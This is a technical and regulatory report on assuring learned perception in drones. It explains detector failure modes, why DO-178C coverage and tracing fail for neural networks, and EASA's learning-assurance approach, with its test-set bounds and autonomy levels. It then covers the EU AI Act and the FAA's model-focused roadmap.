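# Safety and Assurance of AI Perception in Drones and Other Robots: Standards, Certification and Liability

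## How drones use learned perception, and why normal aircraft approval does not fit it

Learned perception uses neural networks to turn sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as an aircraft ahead, a cable across the path or a person on the landing pad. Drones (aircraft with no pilot on board) depend on it more the farther they fly from the people responsible for them. Robots that share warehouse floors and pavements with people also depend on it. A neural network is a program that computes its output by repeatedly multiplying and adding numbers, starting with its input. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large network has millions of them. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many example images until the outputs match the right answers closely enough.

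The learned component consists of the neural network and the software that prepares its input and processes its output. European regulators and the aviation standards bodies call it the machine learning constituent. Before an operator can fly a drone that uses one among other aircraft, someone has to justify confidence that the component meets its requirements, which engineers call assurance. Aviation has decades of practice in assurance for ordinary software, but that practice relies on assumptions that don't hold for neural networks.

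### From sensor to flight decision

A delivery drone is crossing an alpine valley while a paraglider drifts towards its route. The drone's forward camera records perhaps thirty frames a second. For each frame, a neural network receives the colour and brightness of every pixel and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "aircraft" or "bird" and a score between 0 and 1. A few lines of ordinary code discard the boxes with low scores. The tracker, usually conventional software too, then matches boxes between frames and joins those that plausibly belong to one moving object into a track with an estimated position and speed. It drops a box that appears only once, and it keeps a track if the network returns nothing for a frame or two. The final stage compares each track with the drone's planned path and, if the two will pass too close, commands a turn, a climb or a stop.

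Cameras are cheap and light and measure direction well, but they measure distance badly because a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves and works in darkness and cloud, but at coarser resolution. Microphones can pick up an engine outside the camera's view, though sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre. Designers often combine several of these sensors.

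Learned perception has four main uses on a drone. The one that worries aviation regulators most is detect and avoid, which means noticing other aircraft and keeping clear of them without a pilot on board. Some aircraft are easy to notice because they broadcast their position by radio, through a system called ADS-B. Others broadcast nothing. *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*, a paper by Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues on a Swiss test facility, counts paragliders, birds and hobby drones among these "non-cooperative" users of the air, and warns that good results against broadcasting traffic do not carry over to them. The drone can find them only with its own sensors, which capture little detail at a distance. A light aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan, two kilometres away, covers about nineteen pixels in a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels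 over a 60-degree view. At a closing speed of 85 metres a second, it arrives in under 25 seconds.

Obstacle avoidance deals with closer, mostly stationary things such as wires, branches, cranes and walls. Choosing a landing site means finding the pad, or in an emergency any clear patch of ground, and checking that nobody is on it. Visual navigation software works out where the drone is by matching the camera's view of the ground against a map or stored images, which matters when the satellite signal fails or is jammed. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), an end-to-end design for drone autonomy, also allows for neural networks in planning and control.

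### How a detector goes wrong

A missed detection occurs when the perception component does not report an object that is present. If a detect-and-avoid system misses a paraglider, the drone keeps flying towards it without manoeuvring. A drone that misses a person on its landing pad descends onto them.

A false detection is a report of an object that is not there, caused for example by glare, a cloud edge or dirt on the lens. This is often a safe way to fail, but a drone that swerves to avoid a nonexistent object may swerve into real traffic, and one that keeps breaking off its landing will eventually run low on battery. Operators who get many false alarms are also tempted to switch the function off.

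A localisation error occurs when the component correctly detects an object but gets its position wrong. If it overestimates the distance to another aircraft, the drone turns too late, and if it gets the direction wrong, the drone may turn towards the aircraft. Most errors in visual navigation are of this kind, because the software is estimating the drone's own position. If that estimate is wrong, the drone can fly into a hillside or into airspace that its operator had promised to avoid.

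Developers can reduce missed detections by lowering the score threshold, but this usually produces more false ones. They track this trade-off with recall, the share of real objects that the component reports, and precision, the share of its reports that correspond to real objects. Neither ratio is enough to show that the component is safe. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, give the example of a model that must recognise an object with 98% probability and passes a test of this requirement. A safety engineer would still need to know what happens in the other 2% of cases, and whether the 98% figure holds for untested images.

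A network that detects aircraft in 98% of frames may have only scattered, harmless gaps, or it may miss every aircraft in one kind of light. Suppose the tracker loses an aircraft only after five misses in a row. If misses were independent, the chance of five together would be 0.02 to the fifth power, or about three in a billion. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that misses a white aircraft against a hazy slope in one frame will probably miss it in the next thirty.

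Developers also cannot guess where a vision system will fail by asking what would confuse a person. Bolck and colleagues point out that computer vision, because it works statistically, makes mistakes that people typically would not. *DeepXplore*, a paper on automated testing of neural networks, describes a steering network that turned correctly on one road image but turned into the guard rail on a slightly darker version of the same image.

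### The normal route to approval

Approval of an aircraft system begins with engineers listing the ways each function can fail and classifying each failure by its worst effect on people and the aircraft. For large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a maximum probability per flight hour for each class of severity. Under this guidance, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Severity also determines the assurance level, from A down to E, which sets how much evidence the software's developers must produce. *DO-178C Guidance*, from Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, gives the number of objectives at each level of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

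| Worst effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour (large aeroplanes) | Assurance level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
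| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 |

These probabilities are not targets for drones, but the same grading logic applies. The level depends on what the software is used for. For example, Luettig and colleagues built a small learned component that identifies which lamp is plugged into an aircraft's electronics. The same function would need level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting.

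Probabilities work well for parts that wear out, but a software mistake is there from the first flight and can go unnoticed until a particular input triggers it. Engineers used to find such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems, since nobody can list all the states or run all the tests. It lets developers rely instead on a disciplined development process, with the rigour set by the severity of failure. ARP4754B sets out that process for whole aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C does so for the software inside them. DO-178C is voluntary. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable means of showing compliance, though not the only one, but a developer who chooses it should meet every objective for the assigned level.

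Developers write down what the system must do, refine this into high-level requirements for the software, and refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They then link everything in both directions so that, as *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) puts it, every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement to code. This ensures that no requirement is missed and no code is included without a reason.

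Testing follows the same links. The developers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which they call structural coverage. For the most critical software they have to go further and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Take the rule "brake if the radar or the camera reports an obstacle, and the drone is airborne", which has the same shape as an example in Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

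1. Camera alone reports, drone on the ground: no braking.
2. Radar alone reports, drone airborne: braking.
3. Neither reports, drone airborne: no braking.
4. Camera alone reports, drone airborne: braking.

Only the radar changes between tests 2 and 3, and the outcome changes with it. Tests 3 and 4 isolate the camera in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate being airborne. If no test reaches some of the code, either the developers forgot a test or a requirement, or the code contains a function that nobody asked for.

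### Where the method breaks

The first difficulty is writing the requirements. A developer can write "report every aircraft within two kilometres", but cannot break that down into statements about pixels that a programmer could implement, which is why a neural network is needed. Instead, as Luettig and colleagues describe it, datasets, metrics and algorithms define the behaviour indirectly. But if the training images are the specification, a collection with no paragliders in it is not wrong, because there is nothing to compare it with. Somebody therefore has to write requirements for the data and for the conditions in which the component must work, and then judge whether the images meet them.

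Tracing is the next problem. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) go through DO-178C objective by objective and conclude that nobody can in practice map the value of a weight to a function that the network performs. They also reject treating the weights as a configuration table, which DO-178C lets developers keep separate from the code, because developers would then have to verify all behaviour that results from the table's contents. That is feasible for a short table but not for millions of weights.

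Structural coverage fails in a stranger way, because developers can achieve it in full and learn nothing. Each neuron, the basic unit of a network, does the same small sum:

output = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are weights, and b is one more trained number. The code that computes this is a short loop with almost no branches, and all of it runs for any image. In *DeepXplore*, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code in most of the networks tested but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

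Researchers therefore tried counting the neurons that tests activate instead of the lines of code they run. That measure turned out to be too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and faulty behaviour still turned up after coverage had reached 100%. Sun and colleagues proposed something closer to the braking example. Their tests must include pairs of inputs for which one neuron switches on or off while the rest of its layer stays the same, and a neuron in the next layer switches as a result. Tests built this way did expose errors, but a higher score may not mean a better set of tests. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) took 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and compared each set's coverage on this measure with its share of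 adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to fool the network. The correlation was −0.54, so the sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of the inputs that caused errors. The trial used only one network, one collection of small pictures and one method of attack, and drones will meet natural conditions such as haze far more often than deliberate attacks. Still, the result gives little support for using coverage to help decide when testing may stop, as DO-178C does.

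A neural network with frozen weights does fixed arithmetic, so the same image gives the same boxes every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) both call neural networks non-deterministic, which is a common but misleading explanation of why normal aircraft approval does not fit them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also quotes a better explanation from a study of design assurance for neural networks: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." A tester can easily repeat a test but cannot infer from one image how the network will respond to the next.

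Duplication, the usual defence against single failures, also helps less than it might seem to, because two networks trained on the same images may well miss the same aircraft. Luettig and colleagues note that there is no proof that learned components fail independently. They add that a network's confidence scores can be unreliable on unfamiliar data, which makes it hard to know when to hand over to a backup.

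### What the industry concluded in 2021

SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which are behind many of these standards, set up a joint committee on the problem. On 30 April 2021 the committee issued a statement of concerns, numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compares the existing standards for systems, software and hardware with the way developers typically build learned components, and outlines what a new standard would need. EUROCAE, announcing *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*, called it an analysis of why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used". Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the standards are not adequate for safety-critical AI and that the industry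 will have to develop new means of compliance.

Dmitriev and colleagues accept the diagnosis but think it is too broad for the lower software levels. They propose training the network before the software process begins, then treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so developers would not have to trace the weights and could meet the remaining objectives by ordinary means. The argument is sound within its limits, but it relies on DO-178C not requiring scrutiny of the inside of level D software, and it does not explain what the network does. Level D also covers only failures with minor effects, so a component that is the drone's only protection against hitting a paraglider is unlikely to qualify.

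Aviation has some experience with equipment that is right only most of the time. Luettig and colleagues point to satellite navigation, where one American standard requires a position within 0.124 nautical miles 95% of the time, and to landing systems for low visibility, which an applicant can show to be good enough with at least 46 successful approaches. If none fail, 46 approaches support a success rate of about 95%, at 90% confidence. Luettig and colleagues would like similar guidance for learned components. The comparison is useful but limited, because engineers can model satellite errors from geometry and signal physics but have no such model for what a network will miss.

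The joint committee is still writing the new standard, which will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to Luettig and colleagues, it will cover lower-criticality uses of networks trained on labelled examples at first. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gave December 2026 as the target date.

### Which drones have to meet these demands

Most drones are never assessed against DO-178C. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) divides drone operations by risk into three categories. The open category needs no authorisation in advance. The Digital Platform for Unmanned Aviation's *Differentiation of the operating categories of drones*, a German government guide, gives its limits as under 25 kilograms, no higher than 120 metres, within the pilot's sight and never over assemblies of people. Operations beyond those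 limits generally fall into the specific category, for which the operator assesses the risk and usually asks the authority for permission. Chirea's *UAS operations in the specific category* lists flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) as an example. In the certified category, *Regulation 2019/947* requires the authority to certify both the drone and its operator and, where applicable, license the pilot, much as with a crewed aircraft. The American rules correspond only roughly to these categories. Part 107 of the FAA's rules covers small drones within sight, like the open category, and the FAA has mostly allowed BVLOS flights through case-by-case waivers. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes the proposed Part 108, which would replace those waivers with a standing framework and serve much of the same purpose as the specific category. Type certification corresponds to the certified category.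 Part 108 is not yet final. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported on 3 December that the text had been under White House review since 10 July, with a legal deadline of 7 December.

The proposal would also change what a drone has to detect. Ryan explains that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would, in some circumstances, have to give way to drones, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. That would shift part of the job of detection from the drone's learned component to a human pilot, who would have to spot a small drone in time to avoid it.

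Learned perception matters most in the specific category and its American equivalents. These flights are risky enough to require evidence of safety, but the drones are often too cheap and change too quickly for the full certification process used for airliners. People disagree about what evidence should be enough. Some want proof that the developers found and corrected errors in the data and training, which is called learning assurance. Others would rather measure the finished model's performance, restrict where the drone flies while it builds up a record, or use a simpler, trusted monitor that can override the model, which is called run-time assurance. If a drone does hit a paraglider, the operator, the manufacturer or the supplier that trained the model will have to pay.

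## The view that the training process must be assured

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in the EU and drafts the EU's drone rules. It wants developers to show how a learned component acquired its behaviour, as well as how it performs in tests. Training sets a network's weights, so a mistake in the training images or labels can affect its behaviour, and a reviewer who never looks at that data will not find the mistake. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) wrote that "the behaviour of the model cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

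Suppose a delivery drone hovers above a customer's garden while a network checks images from its downward camera for any person, animal or object on the landing pad. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists this use, along with detect and avoid, among those EASA is considering. The network finds 99% of the people in the developers' test images. But if everyone in those images is an adult standing in daylight, that figure does not show whether the network would detect a toddler lying on a grey blanket. The fault is in the image collection, so ten thousand more test images from it would not help, and someone has to examine how the developers gathered it.

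These checks are part of learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) quotes EASA's full definition, which requires that errors in the data and training be corrected and that the component meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise and be robust. A network generalises if it performs about as well on new images from the intended conditions as it did in development. It is robust if it keeps working acceptably when something such as dirt on the lens disturbs or degrades the image.

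### The W-shaped process

EASA worked out the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft, in a project called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), which ended in March 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the result of a second project, which ran until May 2021 and used a system for detecting other aircraft as its example. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and tests checking them up the right. The CoDANN process adds a second V in the middle for data and training, which makes a W.

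The outer strokes of the W are conventional. System engineers start by deciding what the landing-site detector must do. For instance, it might have to report any person within three metres of the pad's centre, from any height between 5 and 40 metres, at least 99% of the time. They also set the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the garden drone, these might be daylight, no more than light rain, and grass, gravel or paving without snow. Daedalean's landing aid for small aeroplanes is similarly limited to hard-surface runways in daytime and good visibility, according to the aviation news service AIN (2024).

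Developers also use the domain to work out which images they need. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls it crucial to the developer's case for this reason. Four kinds of light, five surfaces, three ranges of height and three kinds of weather already give the garden drone's developers 180 combinations to photograph, not counting what people wear or whether they are lying down. If the engineers forget to write down a condition, nobody will think to photograph it.

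The next stage is data management, in which the developers collect the images, mark the people in them, and check the images and labels against written requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labelling. A labeller who overlooks a child half hidden by a hedge teaches the network to overlook such children. The developers then divide the images into three sets: a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set used only at the end. All the images of one garden should go into the same set, because otherwise a network could do well in the test by memorising gardens.

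Before training starts, the developers write down which networks they will try, how they will measure them, how they will choose between them and what software and hardware they will use. This stops them from later picking whichever measure makes the result look best. They train and compare the candidates, then run the best one on the test set. Cima and colleagues allow several models to be tested on the same set, but warn that this can invalidate the guarantees if it isn't carefully controlled. The developers report the failures to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole drone. If most of the people the network missed were wearing dark clothes at dusk, the engineers might ban landings at dusk or add a thermal camera.

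Developers train the network on powerful computers, but the drone carries only a small circuit board, so they often compress it to fit, for example by rounding each weight from 32 bits to 8. This can change the network's answers. If a person lying on the pad scored 0.51 before compression and 0.49 after it, and the software discards scores below 0.50, the drone no longer detects that person. The developers therefore have to repeat their checks on the version that will fly, measuring its accuracy, speed and memory use. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite an EASA objective, LM-06, under which developers must document every such transformation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If the manufacturer later changes the board, it has to work out which objectives it must meet again.

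Finally, an independent check establishes whether the developers used the data correctly throughout and whether the data met the requirements. The system engineers then return to ordinary testing, such as flying the finished drone over dummies on a pad.

### How many test images are enough

EASA also wants a number for generalisation. Objective LM-04, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, calls for quantifiable bounds on how much worse the network might do on new data. The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. Suppose the developers try a fixed network on n independent images and count the share it gets wrong. The chance that this share understates the true error rate by e or more is at most exp(−2ne²). Setting that chance equal to a small number d and solving for e gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − d:

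true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/d) / 2n )

For 99.9% confidence, d is 0.001 and ln(1/d) is about 6.91. A margin of one percentage point then requires 6.91 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500 images. If the landing-site detector gets 2% of those images wrong, its true error rate is below 3% with 99.9% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many images, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points requires about 3.5 million.

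The size of the network does not appear in the formula, so the bound works as well for a hundred million weights as for a hundred. But it relies on three conditions. First, the developers must have fixed the network before they looked at the test results. If they fix 100 candidates in advance, test them all and keep the best, they have to replace d with d/100, which widens the margin only to 1.3 points. If they redesign the network after each look at the results, this correction no longer works, and the test set gradually becomes training data. Second, the images must be independent, but the roughly 34,500 frames in nineteen minutes of video are not. Third, the images must come from the same mix of conditions that the drone will meet in service.

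Even when all three conditions hold, the bound applies only to the average. If 690 of the 34,500 images show gardens at dusk, the margin for dusk alone is seven percentage points. A network could fail badly at dusk without much effect on its overall score.

Theorists have also tried to bound the error using the training images, so that developers would not have to set so many images aside. This is difficult because the network was selected for doing well on those images. The simplest remedy is to make the bound hold for every network that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the formula has to allow for all of them, as it did for the 100 candidates. With 100,000 training images, the margin is about 1,050 percentage points, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. More refined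 methods give smaller margins by accounting for the kind of network that training tends to find, but the margins are usually still too large to be useful for large networks.

### What happened when researchers tried the objectives

EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find methods developers could use to meet the hardest objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project from May 2022 to May 2024, on a budget that EASA puts at 1.475 million euros. They tried existing methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and reproducing the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

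Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues found in *MLEAP Final Report* that theoretical bounds on generalisation could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for the deep networks that vision systems generally use. Some measures based on the size of the weights were misleading, because they correlated negatively with generalisation. The project also tested two ways to compensate for unbalanced training data in the ACAS Xu task, and neither clearly improved generalisation. That is discouraging for a landing-site detector, whose developers will always have more pictures of empty lawns than of lawns with small children on them.

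Completeness of the data was even harder to establish. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a collection is complete and representative, and no method they tested could isolate even a few of them. The methods helped experts organise their assessment, but the experts still had to make the judgement. This weakens EASA's case considerably, because the main reason for examining the process was the chance to catch gaps in the data.

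The project could verify robustness mostly locally. A tool might prove that the network will still detect a person in one picture of a lawn if the brightness changes by up to 5%, but the proof does not extend to other pictures. Belkacem and colleagues think such checks are still worth having, especially combined with statistical tests, and conclude that developers can apply EASA's requirements on stability and robustness. They are less confident about the usual accuracy figures, which, as Luettig and colleagues also pointed out, do not show what happens in the cases the network gets wrong.

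So developers have a fairly clear list of objectives but much less help meeting them. Werner points out that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

### Why it matters whether anyone is watching

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by what the human does, so a landing-site detector can fall into any of the three main levels without any change to its weights.

| EASA level | Role of the human | The landing-site detector at this level |
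|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The system informs or advises a person, who decides | It marks people on the remote pilot's screen, and the pilot decides whether to land |
| 2: human–AI teaming | The system decides or acts under human oversight | It breaks off the landing by itself while a pilot watches and can override it |
| 3: advanced automation | A person intervenes little or not at all in real time | It decides whether to land with nobody watching |

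Level 0 covers systems that gather and analyse information without any link to decisions. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could do.

An unsupervised drone falls in level 3 because nobody can catch its mistakes in time. The boundary with level 2 is harder to apply when one pilot supervises twenty drones. A drone descending from 30 metres at 3 metres a second reaches the ground in ten seconds, and the pilot may be looking at another screen. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. An operator who claims level 2 should therefore have to show that the pilot can actually step in.

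Oversight also affects what the system has to explain. At levels 1 and 2, the pilot needs to understand an alert well enough to act on it. Without a pilot, explanations mainly serve engineers and accident investigators. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance also calls for recorded data that lets engineers and investigators monitor the system in service and reconstruct what it did.

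### Which of the texts are final

EASA set out its objectives in a concept paper, first published in December 2021. The second issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, followed in March 2024. EASA does not regard it as definitive guidance, but can refer to it in the formal documents of a certification project. EASA had already shown how to give the first issue legal force through a special condition, which adds requirements where the existing ones do not cover a novel design. The special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) supplements the rules for small aeroplanes and requires the applicant to comply with every applicable objective of the 2021 paper. It was prompted by projects that proposed to put a neural network on board.

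After the United Kingdom left the EU's aviation system, its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) consulted on adopting 21 of EASA's special conditions, including this one. CAA's *Adoption of new Special Conditions in relation to Airworthiness* records five responses, all in favour and none with technical comments. In April 2024 the CAA announced that it would adopt the conditions. By then EASA had replaced the 2021 paper to which this condition refers.

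EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the draft covers only levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, includes both of the main EU drone regulations among the laws to amend. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or the second proposal.

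Work on Level 3 is further behind. EASA first addressed it in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, which also covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) described operations in which the human would be "either remotely present, or not present" and invited comments until 12 August. The paper is still a proposed issue, so the manufacturer of a delivery drone that lands unwatched has EASA's draft paper to work from, but no proposed rule.

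ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard that would supply much of the detail, has not been published either. The first ballot at SAE International, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and gives June 2027 as the expected date for the supporting reports, including one on use cases.

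The first release will apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only to networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only up to assurance level C. EASA has set the same limits for its first approvals. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not accept a lower level for a network merely because the network is part of a larger system. On the scale for large aeroplanes, a failure that could seriously injure or kill someone on the pad would require level B. If a drone's network is the only thing that protects that person, the first release may well not cover it. The manufacturer would then have to add another protection so that a missed detection alone could not cause the injury.

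### How the EU's AI Act reaches drones

Most requirements of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), a general law on artificial intelligence, do not apply directly to drones. Annex I lists the product laws under which an AI safety component can count as high-risk. For products covered by Section A of the list, manufacturers must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Section B includes the aviation Basic Regulation, as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft and their parts. For these, Article 108 instead provides that the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

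Those requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They overlap heavily with EASA's objectives, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to them. But the Commission is the one that must take them into account. Drone manufacturers will have to meet them only in the form that aviation rules set, and only from the date those rules specify.

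In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in Section A products. Neither deadline applies to drones, which are in Section B.

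The Omnibus changed aviation law slightly by extending the duty to take the Act's requirements into account to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The EU called this a technical correction. The articles on unmanned aircraft are not among the seven because Article 108 had already covered them. The Omnibus also moved machinery, which includes many ground robots, from Section A to Section B, and obliged the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

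A new definition of "safety component" may matter more to drone manufacturers. An AI system now counts as one on this ground only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance do not count, even inside a regulated product. A network that checks whether anyone is standing on the pad clearly qualifies, but one that centres the drone on the pad might not if its supplier describes it as a way to deliver parcels more precisely, even though an error could still put the drone on top of someone. Aviation authorities can demand evidence for the second network under their own safety rules, which narrows the gap, but the Act would not oblige the Commission to consider the Act's requirements for that network.

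### Whether anyone has got through

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, wrote that several companies had applied to EASA and that they expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. There is no clear sign that these approvals came. EASA's September 2026 account of its work for the Asian and Pacific authorities lists concept papers, research and a proposed rule, but no approved system.

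The firmest precedent is American and does not involve perception. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The company deliberately chose a function at assurance level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The company and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, but that agreement is not approval of a product. Recommending an altitude is also a much easier problem than interpreting pictures of a garden, because the network's answers can be checked against a conventional program, and no such program exists that is right about every picture.

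### Whether good process means a good detector

A developer could follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a bad model. For example, one team building the landing-site detector might keep perfect records but produce a network that misses 3% of the people on the pad. Another team might keep no records but produce a network that misses 1%, which would be safer for people under the drone.

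EASA can reply that its process includes measuring the product. Developers have to set performance requirements and test the network against them on data they have kept separate, so the first team would fail if the requirement were 99%. The committee behind ED-324 gives much the same answer, calling its approach performance-based because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The records also help an authority decide whether to believe the second team's result. Its 1% means little unless the team stopped changing the network before testing and used independent images like those the drone will meet. Without records, the authority cannot rule out that the network had seen half the test images in training.

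This answer is good when the same team builds and tests the network, but weaker when somebody else does the testing. An outside laboratory could photograph its own gardens, keep the pictures secret and run the frozen network on them. It would then know where the images came from and that the developers had not trained on them, without reading the developers' records. Process evidence would still be useful for tracing the cause of a failure, and for conditions too rare for the laboratory to collect many pictures of. But MLEAP found no reliable way to show that a developer's data was complete for those rare conditions.

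## The view that the trained model itself must be measured

The FAA would rather start by evaluating the finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency criticizes ED-324/ARP6983, the unfinished industry standard, for concentrating on how developers build a learned component at the expense of evaluating the component they install. The safety of a paraglider in the drone's path depends on the installed network, so an authority should find out how often that network misses an aircraft and how it responds to images unlike any in its training data.

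The FAA also doubts that anyone knows enough yet to write general rules. It takes projects one at a time, uses the existing rules where they apply, works out the rest with each company, and plans to generalise once it has seen enough cases. EASA instead wrote its guidance first and expects products to come later.

### The 2024 roadmap

The FAA took up the subject about two years after EASA. In the presentation *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pham (2024), the agency's chief scientist for AI, credits EASA's work with helping to shape the American plan. That plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, came out in August 2024 and is based on seven principles.

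The first is to use existing requirements except where they prove inadequate. American rules for aircraft equipment specify little about technology. They require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures don't create an unacceptable hazard, and the FAA expects these requirements to be adequate for neural networks too. It doesn't expect the same of the guidance that supports the rules, such as DO-178C, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. So the agency wants new ways of showing compliance but sees no need yet for new law. It also addresses only safety, whereas EASA's 2025 draft covers ethics as well.

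Another principle is to treat AI as an algorithm and never as a colleague, partly because of where responsibility lies. When automation takes over a pilot's task, the designer becomes responsible for making sure it is done correctly, and the FAA insists that the AI itself "is not accountable for anything".

The FAA separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before it flies, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It gives learning systems low priority because nobody could test each version before it flew. Developers may collect footage from a frozen network in service and retrain it, but every new version needs its own safety assurance. That would be a burden for a drone company used to updating its software every few weeks. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future*, an account of an industry panel, that Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation would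 like periodic updates without full recertification. Durand conceded that regulators and industry still have to work out how to allow this.

The remaining principles are to work step by step, begin where the risk is low, and adopt industry standards as they become available. The FAA calls small drones "ideal vehicles" for early experience, because society accepts more risk from them than from scheduled passenger flights. It suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for systems that could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, such systems would normally require level A.

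This makes the proposal by Dmitriev and colleagues more useful than it first appeared, since DO-178C does not require developers to trace the weights at level D. But the leniency makes sense only for harms that are less serious or less likely when the drone is smaller. A two-kilogram drone that falls will probably not hit anyone. If it flies into a paraglider's canopy, the paraglider may die, so a developer can't assume that level D is enough for detect and avoid. The people under the flight path also take part in this early experience, even if they haven't agreed to.

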